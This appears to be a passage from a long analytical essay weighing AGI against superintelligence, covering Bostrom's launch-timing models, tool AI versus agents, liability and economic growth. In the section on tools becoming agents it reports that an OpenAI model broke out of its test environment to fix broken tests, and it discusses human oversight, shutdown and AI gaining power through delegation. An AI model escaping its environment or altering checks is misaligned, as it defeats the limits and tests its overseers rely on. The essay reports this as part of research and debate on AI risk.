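*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Life expectancy under a constant annual risk *m* is 1/*m*, so the fraction is the value of the life people have now divided by the value of the life they could have. If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and did not improve its quality, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

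**Now or later.** The 97 percent figure has attracted the most attention, but it applies only if the alternative is never. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Maximising expected years of life under these assumptions gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

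(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*),

where *k* is the rate at which the risk is falling. If it falls by 10 percent a year (*k* is about 0.105), people should launch when it reaches 19 percent. If it halves every year, they should hold out for 3.4 percent. So on Bostrom's own assumptions, anyone who expects reasonable progress in safety should turn down risks far smaller than 97 percent.

The waits themselves are mostly short. With the risk falling by 10 percent a year, people would wait 8 months if it started at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it started at 50 percent. Very slow progress can make the wait longer or remove the reason to wait at all. (One entry in Bostrom's table is wrong, as a reader pointed out under the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. For a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

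Many people discount the future, valuing a year of life in the distant future less than next year. This makes a big difference in Bostrom's model, because most of the benefit arrives centuries from now. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 40 more years of expected life are worth about 18 years today, while 1,400 are worth about 33. Discounting therefore lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises back to 72 percent. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

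Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it is a fair bet in a model that only adds up years. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion by making each extra year worth less than the one before. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the 97 percent threshold would fall to 83 percent. His main version combines risk aversion with 3 percent discounting and a doubling in the quality of life. In it, people facing a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would wait 1.1 years and then launch at a risk of 17.9 percent, which is still high. Without risk aversion, they would launch at once.

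### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He bases this advice on a model in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, where AGI-ready systems already exist, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that.

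If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. If AGI is five years away by default but developers can reach it sooner, the best plan in the model is to skip all five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years, because a year of safety work on the finished system achieves more than a year of safety work without it.

The lengths of these pauses depend heavily on the assumed schedule of safety progress. The pause lengths that recur in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years) are exactly the points at which the assumed progress slows down. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting a slowdown, such as researchers' tendency to solve the easiest problems first. But nobody has measured how quickly safety research would progress on a system of this kind. If the fast period lasted ten years, the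 optimal pause in the model would often be much longer.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch a system early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He says his analysis is not a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Putting AGI into the baseline

In the paper, Bostrom declines to define AGI and superintelligence separately, saying that his points don't depend on where the line between them falls. That is reasonable if the choice is between advanced AI and none, but for anyone deciding whether to stop at AGI, the line matters more than anything else in the model. The 40-year baseline is how long people can expect to live with no further help from AI, and any AI good enough to defeat ageing could provide the 1,400 years. Because the model only compares getting all the benefits of advanced AI with getting none,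 it can't show which kind of AI people need.

If AGI alone would raise remaining life expectancy to *L* years, going on to superintelligence increases life expectancy only if the extra risk is below 1 − *L*/1,400. This is the rule from the earlier model of stopping at AGI, with *f*, the share of the total good that AGI would achieve, equal to *L*/1,400. The rule gives Bostrom's 97 percent when *f* is 3 percent, which presupposes that premise 1 is false.

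| Life expectancy with AGI alone | Acceptable extra risk, now or never | The same with 3% discounting | Wait if the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year (no discounting) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years (Bostrom's baseline) | 97% | 44% | 8 months |
| 60 years | 96% | 34% | 4 years |
| 200 years | 86% | 12% | 16 years |
| 700 years | 50% | 2% | 32 years |
| 1,260 years | 10% | 0.3% | 53 years |

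The first column of risks is surprisingly favourable to Bostrom's case. An AGI that cured most cancers and heart disease but left ageing alone might raise *L* to 60 years, which barely changes the threshold. Even if *L* were 200 years, five times what people have now, someone who cares only about expected years would accept an 86 percent chance of death.

The other two columns are much less favorable to going on to superintelligence. With modest discounting, an AGI that got people to 200 years would bring the acceptable risk down to 12 percent. Someone who doesn't discount, but can wait, should wait 16 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's baseline. The longest waits are probably too long, because they assume that safety research keeps reducing the risk by 10 percent a year for decades. All the rows also assume that AGI's medical benefits arrive immediately. How large *L* could be depends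 on what human-level AI could do for medicine.

If building AGI has its own one-off chance of killing everyone, that chance doesn't affect the later decision about whether to go on to superintelligence, because people who stop and people who go on have both already survived it. It does affect whether to build AGI in the first place. In this model, AGI that would give people 200 years is worth building at any risk below 80 percent.

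A danger that continues year after year strengthens the case for going on if superintelligence would remove it. Suppose AGI would let people live 700 years on average, but a world full of AGI also had a 0.5 percent chance every year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, perhaps from an engineered pandemic. Life expectancy would then be only 156 years. If superintelligence removed the danger and let people live 1,400 years, the acceptable risk of going on would rise from 50 to 89 percent. But if the same danger continued afterwards, people would live only 175 years, and the acceptable risk would be just 11 percent. The claim that only superintelligence could guard against other catastrophic technologies is therefore important to the argument.

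The argument for going on is far stronger if superintelligence would make the world safe in a way that AGI could not. Bostrom asserts that superintelligence would make the world safe but doesn't discuss whether AGI could do the same. One reader on LessWrong, who thinks people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without full autonomy and generality, still worries that only something far more capable than people could stop destructive technologies from spreading. That worry is hard to dismiss, but AGI could also work on vaccines, detection and computer security, and a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody would otherwise have had. Without an estimate of how these effects balance, there is no more reason to accept the 89 percent figure than the 11 percent one.

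Against the 40-year baseline, doubling the quality of life hardly changed the threshold, because the gain in lifespan already accounted for nearly all of it. Quality matters much more when the baseline includes AGI. If AGI gave people 700 years, and superintelligence doubled both the length and the quality of their lives, the acceptable risk would be 75 percent, compared with 50 percent if only the length doubled. The more AGI achieves in medicine, the more the case for going on depends on superintelligence improving life in other ways, which are much harder to specify than a lower death rate.

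### Earlier medical breakthroughs

Bostrom nearly makes this recalculation himself. He writes that a medical breakthrough before the launch, especially an effective treatment for ageing, could make the best launch date considerably later. The breakthrough could come from ordinary research, from AI short of AGI, or from specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment. He also suggests that if people merely became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would live to see it.

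His tables give this only partial support. They assume that the annual risk of death drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI-ready systems exist, before anyone deploys them. These are the recommended pauses in the scenario described above, where such systems already exist:

| Risk when AGI becomes available | Normal mortality, 3% discounting | Very low mortality, 3% discounting | Very low mortality, lower discount rate |
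| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At a 20 percent risk and 3 percent discounting, almost abolishing death from ageing makes no difference to the pause. Bostrom attributes the small effect to discounting and to the assumption that most of the safety gains come early. Another reason matters more for the sufficiency claim. In the last two columns, people already have the death rate that superintelligence was supposed to bring, so launching it adds no years of life. The only remaining reason to launch is that life afterwards would be better, and the models these tables extend assume it would be twice as good. If AGI had already brought that improvement too, launching would only add risk.

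Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He is probably right, but treatments designed by a superintelligence would face some of the same delays. His models assume that people get their new life expectancy on the day of the launch. A 20-year rollout would reduce the 1,400 years to about 865, since many people would die before the treatments reached them. This hardly affects the comparison with never launching, but it weakens the claim that superintelligence would save people whom AGI would be too slow to help.

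Another LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of life extension without superintelligence, although Bostrom agrees that such life extension would change his conclusions. In reply to a related comment, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He added that if people could somehow become both individually and collectively safe, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach. So if AGI could provide both kinds of safety, Bostrom's reasoning would support a long stop at AGI, though not necessarily a permanent one.

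### Future generations

Many of the replies object to the person-affecting view. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, calls it a "sociopathic" basis for decisions that affect all of society. He points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's existence on very slim chances of immortality. Häggström finds the view an especially odd choice for Bostrom, whose earlier work made the well-being of enormous future populations a central concern. He suspects that it lets Bostrom reach reckless conclusions without taking responsibility for them.

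Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that working out what each part implies is a normal way to do philosophy. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they gave weight to everyone who might ever live, and that they often leave future generations with large debts.

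Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. The objection is a serious one, because the model's results change a lot when people give the future even a little weight. One reader recalculated the waits for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and those people would still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120. If they would give up half, every wait in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least 28 years.

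The person-affecting case for hurrying therefore depends on people placing almost no value on humanity's survival after their own deaths. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake balance old people who would wait for their grandchildren's. But this includes only relatives who are already alive.

Häggström doubts that the model captures what living people want even for themselves. He suggests that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Nobody seems to have surveyed people on this, and their answers to such a strange question may not be very stable. Even so, his objection is a serious problem for a model whose relevance rests mainly on serving the interests of people alive today.

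### Who consents to the operation

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point on LessWrong. In Bostrom's version of the surgery, Kulveit wrote, the patient's preferences don't count, and a utilitarian planner decides when to operate.

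Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. He also expects the real decision to be made through processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it useful for people to know which way they would want to influence it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still fails, because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas someone who refuses superintelligence faces the same risk as everyone else once any developer launches it.

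Consent would matter even if everybody accepted Bostrom's model and cared only about themselves, because they would still want different launch dates. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 5 years left to live should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and suggests that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, including many who are old or ill, would favour an earlier launch. A healthy 20-year-old would then have to accept a much higher risk of death than their own interests justify, for the benefit of people who can't wait that long.

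## Two views that reject the line between AGI and superintelligence

Those who argue for stopping at AGI and those who argue for going on to superintelligence both assume that AGI is a distinct stage, where developers could pause and decide what to do next. Aguirre would stop before AGI and build AI tools instead. Other writers think the line between AGI and superintelligence means little. Some argue that enough fast copies of an AGI would be superhuman as a group. Others argue that an AI's effect on the world depends less on its intelligence than on the power people give it.

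### Aguirre's tool AI

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre is least worried by tools with only one of the three properties that together make full AGI, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go program AlphaGo (superhuman). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and developers would have to work hard to manage them. An "oracle", for example, knows a great deal about everything but only answers questions.

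Aguirre also permits general systems at human level, as long as they aren't superhuman. That would include an AI that matched the median lawyer, programmer and accountant, so Aguirre might allow many of the same systems as someone who would stop at a modest AGI.

For work that needs both breadth and superhuman skill, Aguirre would combine several AI components with ordinary software into a system that people can monitor. No single component would come close to AGI, although the whole system might be very capable. People would make the important decisions. Where the system acted alone, its developers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

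The most ambitious version of this is a mathematical proof that a system has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 such proofs were feasible only for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre hoped that AI would extend them. The AI-written mathematics of 2026 makes this hope more reasonable, but it doesn't help with stating the property precisely, which a proof also requires. That is easy for a property like "the off switch cuts the power" but not for one like "the system will never talk anyone out of using the off switch."

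Aguirre claims that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants", partly because people have barely begun to use existing AI. Aguirre cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. Narrow systems can also need little computation, and AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. A developer could also split its computing budget evenly between general training and a few specialities, which would give superhuman skill in those areas and near-human ability elsewhere.

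In medicine, Aguirre would give these tools to existing biologists and chemists rather than fill a server farm with "a million digital geniuses". Tools might also help with coordination problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, by modelling each party's incentives, finding agreements that would hold, and mediating disputes. This partly answers de Villiers-Botha, who doubted that more intelligence would solve such problems. But these are mostly hopes, and the closest thing to an estimate, Webb's forecast, covers economic growth rather than medical goals such as ending ageing.

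Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits if humanity waited until it could build AGI safely. "Almost everyone" is fair if the wait lasts a few years, but not if it lasts several decades. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, or one in 13 of those now alive.

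Tool AI adds a third option to the earlier model of stopping at AGI. Suppose tools alone would achieve a fraction *t* of the total good, AGI would achieve *f*, and building AGI carries a probability *q* of losing everything. Building AGI and stopping there is worth *f*(1 − *q*), which beats staying with tools only if

*q* < 1 − *t*/*f*.

If AGI would achieve 80 percent of the total and tools would achieve 60 percent, AGI is worth building at any risk below 25 percent. If tools would achieve 76 percent, the limit falls to 5 percent. The sufficiency claim is true in both cases, because AGI achieves most of what people want, but in the second case the claim gives people very little reason to build AGI.

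AGI might even be worse than tools for some of the things people want. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, who found that automating more parts of people's jobs raises both productivity and wages up to a point. After that, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse, because AI replaces workers entirely. Other writers favour tools out of concern for work and independence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) prefers specialised tools to agents because people keep control of a tool, while an agent makes decisions for them. In *Nature*, *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026) calls for "pro-worker" AI that amplifies human expertise.

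Aguirre's answer to whether tools are manageable is "a clear...maybe". Tools could help criminals make chemical weapons, impersonate people on a huge scale and produce addictive content tailored to each user. Aguirre judges these risks probably manageable as long as the tools stay comparable to "today's most cutting-edge systems", meaning those of March 2025. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that judgement doesn't necessarily apply to them. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI's abilities stay uneven, the first society-wide harms should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Those systems would count as tools.

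### Networks of narrow AI

The German novelist Karl von Wendt would give up general AI as well. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, he argues that an AGI would improve itself into a superintelligence that nobody could control, and that proving it shared human values is probably impossible. A narrow system such as AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so he expects it never to seek power or try to preserve itself. He thinks people could probably control narrow AI by controlling its users, though this would be difficult.

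He expects many narrow AIs, working with one another and with people, to deliver self-driving cars, automated factories and cures for most diseases, and eventually to help people settle other planets. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence could do more, and that building so many separate systems might cost more. But he thinks narrow AI would achieve more than any AGI weak enough for people to control, which contradicts the case for stopping at AGI.

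*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* lists other ways to improve life, including abundant energy, life extension and land value taxes, many of which need no advanced AI. One commenter replied that climate change needs many new ideas, that ideas will become scarce as populations shrink and age, and that AGI would help to supply them. They also thought a much better AlphaFold might be enough to predict what anti-ageing drugs do, without waiting decades to see whether people live longer. Whether narrow AI is enough for a problem may therefore depend on whether researchers lack good predictions or good ideas.

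Von Wendt's proposal is weakest on how the narrow systems would work together. Predicting a protein's shape is one step in making a drug. Someone also has to choose the disease, plan the experiments and notice when a result makes no sense. If people do this, the network can work only as fast as they do. If another AI does it, the network starts to resemble an AGI, which von Wendt lists as a danger.

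In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Translating a document is one such service. Developing new AI services is another, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Together the services could reach superhuman ability at almost everything, though none would need open-ended goals of its own.

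Drexler's model therefore allows for the benefits of superintelligence without a single superintelligent agent. If the model would work, premise 2 of the case for stopping is doubtful, because superhuman ability might add a great deal. Premise 3 would hold for superintelligent agents but not necessarily for superintelligent services. Drexler still thought agents could be dangerous, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that the importance of concerns about them "is assumed, not debated". The same post argues that once people can build a well-behaved AGI, with or without tools as its parts, building a misaligned agent by the same methods is probably trivial.

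### Why tools might become agents

Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011, pointed out that a tool and an agent can share most of their workings. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool shows its answer to a person, while the agent carries the action out. Google Maps suggests a route, for example, while a self-driving car also drives it. Karnofsky took this as good news because programmers could leave out the step of carrying out the action, but it also means that other programmers could add that step back.

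In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that developers and users will be under pressure to turn AI tools, which need human approval to act, into agents that act on their own. Branwen's economic argument is that the person approving each action becomes the slowest part of the process. If that person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. For example, a trading firm whose human overseer takes up half the time before each decision can at most double its speed, and it will lose to firms that remove the overseer.

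People can also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play together in teams, the people at first chose most of the moves. Branwen writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human members, sometimes through mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by giving an answer and taking no action, so with enough training it should never do worse. Acting also helps it learn. It can choose which data to study, look things up and decide how long to think. Similarly, trials that statisticians can stop as soon as the results are clear often need only a fraction of the participants of a fixed-size trial. But the claim that an agent should never do worse assumes that it pursues its users' aims, and if it doesn't, its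 extra abilities are a disadvantage to them.

By late 2026, Branwen's prediction that developers would move towards agents had held up well. He wrote most of the essay before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They add that some of this behaviour appears without anyone asking for it. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to produce its Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Aguirre's approach would instead have given mathematicians better tools.

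The prediction that people would drop out of the process has held up less well so far. OpenAI's agents completed, without help, fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that when they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on work that isn't. Companies' accounts of their agents may also need checking. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use Google's claim to argue for independent evaluation.

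People are still involved largely because agents are unreliable, and that unreliability is a poor long-term safeguard. Suppose a human check costs a company $20 per task and catches 80 percent of errors, and each error costs the company $1,000. The check pays for itself only while the AI gets more than 2.5 percent of its tasks wrong. Once the error rate falls below that, a company that cares only about profit will stop checking.

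Aguirre proposes changing the company's costs through strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. It would apply to AI that combines all three properties, and developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from it. In May 2026 Aguirre expanded on this in the essay series *A Better Path for AI*, the subject of the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026). The announcement, which Donline (2026) reposted, includes a promise of "market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents".

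If each error in the example also did $9,000 of damage to other people and the company had to pay for it, checking would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell to 0.25 percent. Liability would therefore help by keeping people involved until the AI was ten times as reliable as it would otherwise have to be, but it wouldn't keep them involved permanently. It would also do little to prevent the worst disasters, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth.

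Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, calls the decision between tools and agents "a false choice," arguing that someone will inevitably build agents that replace workers. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replies in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute that people can steer which technologies come first, which Drago calls differential technology development. Branwen's position is closer to Drago's than it looks, because Branwen allows that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

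The pressure matters most for general systems. If a laboratory let AlphaFold run its own experiments, it would have an autonomous system that still worked only on proteins. But a very capable oracle already has two of Aguirre's properties, and someone who gave it autonomy would have full AGI. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build such a system so that nobody could easily make it autonomous. Suleyman's plan to limit the autonomy of human-level AI faces the same difficulty.

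### A million copies

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an AGI around the clock, each at ten times human speed. In a year they do almost 44 million years of full-time human work, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. None of the copies has to be cleverer than a capable person, but together they are an example of what Bostrom calls collective and speed superintelligence. On this argument, AGI becomes superhuman in effect as soon as its owner has enough chips to run many fast copies.

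Ten million person-years of work is not the same as ten million years of progress, though. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, and extra copies don't help with those. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, *N* copies running at *v* times human speed finish it faster than one person by a factor of

*v* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

A million copies running at ten times human speed would work about 1,000 times faster than one person if 1 percent of the work is sequential, 100 times faster if 10 percent is, and 20 times faster if half is. These speedups are all far below ten million, but a speedup of 100 would still fit a century of one person's work into a year. These limits count only thinking time, and waiting for experiments would lower them further.

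The copies would also have the same weaknesses. If one makes a mistake because of something missing from its training, the others are likely to miss it when they check the work. Like the companies that Bostrom declined to count as superintelligent, a million copies of a mediocre lawyer might still do worse than one good lawyer. But copies could exchange information much faster than colleagues can, and they would have no careers to compete over. Nobody has yet tested, with a million AGIs, how far they would overcome the usual problems of large organisations.

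If the argument is right, the sufficiency claim becomes easier to believe, because AGI would provide much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. But stopping at AGI becomes harder to define. A law against systems that outperform all humans would still allow a company to run ten million copies of a system that does not outperform any human. To prevent superintelligence of this kind, governments would have to limit how many copies run and how fast. Aguirre's proposed caps on the computing power for *operating* AI would do this.

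Some people conclude that a lasting world with AGI but no superintelligence is unrealistic. *The future will be weirder than that* finds only two futures plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world radically strange. On this view, a huge supply of intelligence is enough to transform the world, whatever existing institutions do.

### Power and institutions

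In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

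Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to change the world, which they don't think follows automatically from intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people in prehistory but far more power, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more technology that adds to the power of whoever uses it. Even if AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025, they expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

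They also expect the effects to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then decide whether to use those products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were putting more emphasis on how much institutions need to change. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly that transformation happens. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share that expectation. Executives racing to build superintelligence and campaigners who want to ban it may both be overestimating what intelligence can do by itself.

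Their main example is medicine. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether clinical trials could become faster, for instance through computer simulation or different regulation, rather than treating their slowness as the end of the discussion, as many people do. The fraction *f* in the earlier model depends on institutions as well as on AI, so a country that made its trials twice as fast could get more out of the same AGI. Such reform might bring some of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, without the risk.

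The normal technology view therefore supports the claim that superintelligence would add little, but it removes much of the reason to prohibit superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer making society more resilient to accidents and attacks.

Institutions slow the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but someone who uses AI to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers doesn't ask for permission. Resilience is a sensible response, but Kapoor and colleagues themselves call it the most neglected defence, so society can't yet rely on it.

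Power and intelligence are also harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. People give power to whoever makes good decisions, and if Branwen is right, companies will hand over more decisions to AI as it gets better at making them. An AI could gain power without seizing it if enough managers found that overruling it cost them money.

The view is most open to challenge in AI research. An AI company needs far less outside approval to change how it does research than a drug company needs to sell a new medicine. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate this research, and plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations with newer models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, slow institutions could still hold back AI's effects on hospitals and courts, but would hold back AI's own progress much less.

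## How much human-level AI could achieve

AGI might be enough for some of what people want from AI but not all of it. Raising living standards mostly requires more skilled work. Curing diseases also requires experiments that take years, however clever the experimenter is. Peace and a stable climate require people to agree with one another.

### A tenfold rise in output

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) estimated what human-level AI would be worth if it gave everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which he set somewhat arbitrarily at the 88th percentile in the United States. Reaching that level everywhere would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, almost tenfold. Discounted at 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year has a present value of about $13,500 trillion. His later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), lowers this to $9,400 trillion if the change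 takes ten years to phase in and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty.

Russell expects general AI to raise world output per person tenfold by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, without needing new inventions. The last tenfold rise, between 1820 and 2010, took railways, electricity, computers and much else. Building a bridge now takes specialists from many disciplines, working through layers of contractors. An AI with all their knowledge could design the bridge and direct the robots that build it, so people could order large projects almost as easily as they now book a flight. In another of Russell's examples, ten people manage 1,000 self-driving taxis, so each person produces a hundred times as much transport as a driver does.

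Most of the rise would come from poorer countries catching up. If everyone alive in 2019 had produced about $75,000 a year, roughly the current American average, world output would already have been nearly $580 trillion. So Russell's scenario mostly requires AI to do what engineers, managers and doctors in rich countries already do, which AGI could do.

But a shortage of skilled people is only one reason billions of people lack technology that already exists. Russell's calculation sets aside politics and economics, and he warns that companies, elites or countries might hoard the benefits. He also assumes that AI can control dexterous robots, whereas AGI as defined here covers only mental work.

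### Labour that people can build

Russell doesn't say how quickly output would rise, but growth models suggest it could happen very fast. A common textbook model makes output *Y* depend on capital *K* (buildings and machines), labour *L* and the level of technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent, because a second machine helps a worker less than the first. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but workers can't be manufactured as machines can.

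If AI could do every job, companies could add labour by buying chips and robots, just as they add other capital. A larger economy would build more machines and more AI workers, which would make it larger again. Because labour could grow along with equipment, the returns to investment would no longer diminish. The economy's growth rate would be the share of output invested, multiplied by the yearly output per dollar of equipment, minus the share of equipment that wears out each year.

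Suppose, for illustration, that a worker with $300,000 of equipment produces $100,000 a year, that people invest 20 percent of output, and that 5 percent of equipment wears out each year. Once AI workers far outnumber human ones, growth depends on how much it costs to build an AI worker that can replace one person:

| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of equipment | Growth per year |
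| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $0.37 | 2% |
| $30,000 | $0.82 | 11% |
| $10,000 | $1.70 | 29% |

The AI workers in this example are no better than people at anything. They only have to be general and cheap. (Chips become obsolete faster than buildings do, so real growth would be slower. If AI workers wore out at 20 percent a year, the last row would fall to about 19 percent.)

According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, output grows by 20 percent a year or more in many growth models once AI can do every task. At 20 percent, output would rise tenfold in about 13 years. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI as making it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He concludes that as computing power expands, the economy automates every task essential to growth, and output then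 grows in line with the supply of computers.

In the same model, Restrepo shows that wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income falls to zero. Most people would then get richer only if they owned some of the computers or if governments taxed the people who did. A superintelligence would not change this, because the problem is who owns the computers.

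### Tasks that hold back the total

All of these results require AI to do every task, or at least every essential one. Many economists doubt that this will happen soon. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between these economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this disagreement. The economists call the tasks that resist automation "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

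Computing is a good precedent for those who expect AI to have modest effects on growth. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this comparison from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

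Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)),

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They assume that software is about 2 percent of the economy and mental work about a third.

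| What AI does with infinite productivity | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2%) | up 1% | up 2% |
| All mental work (33%) | up 19% | up 50% |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times as much | 20 times as much |
| 99.5% of all tasks | about 10 times as much | 200 times as much |

With their preferred value of *σ*, an economy would have to automate nearly everything to grow tenfold. The formula describes an economy like that of the United States, and most of Russell's tenfold rise would come from countries far behind it, so this result doesn't refute him. But it is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI that does only mental work to make rich countries many times richer.

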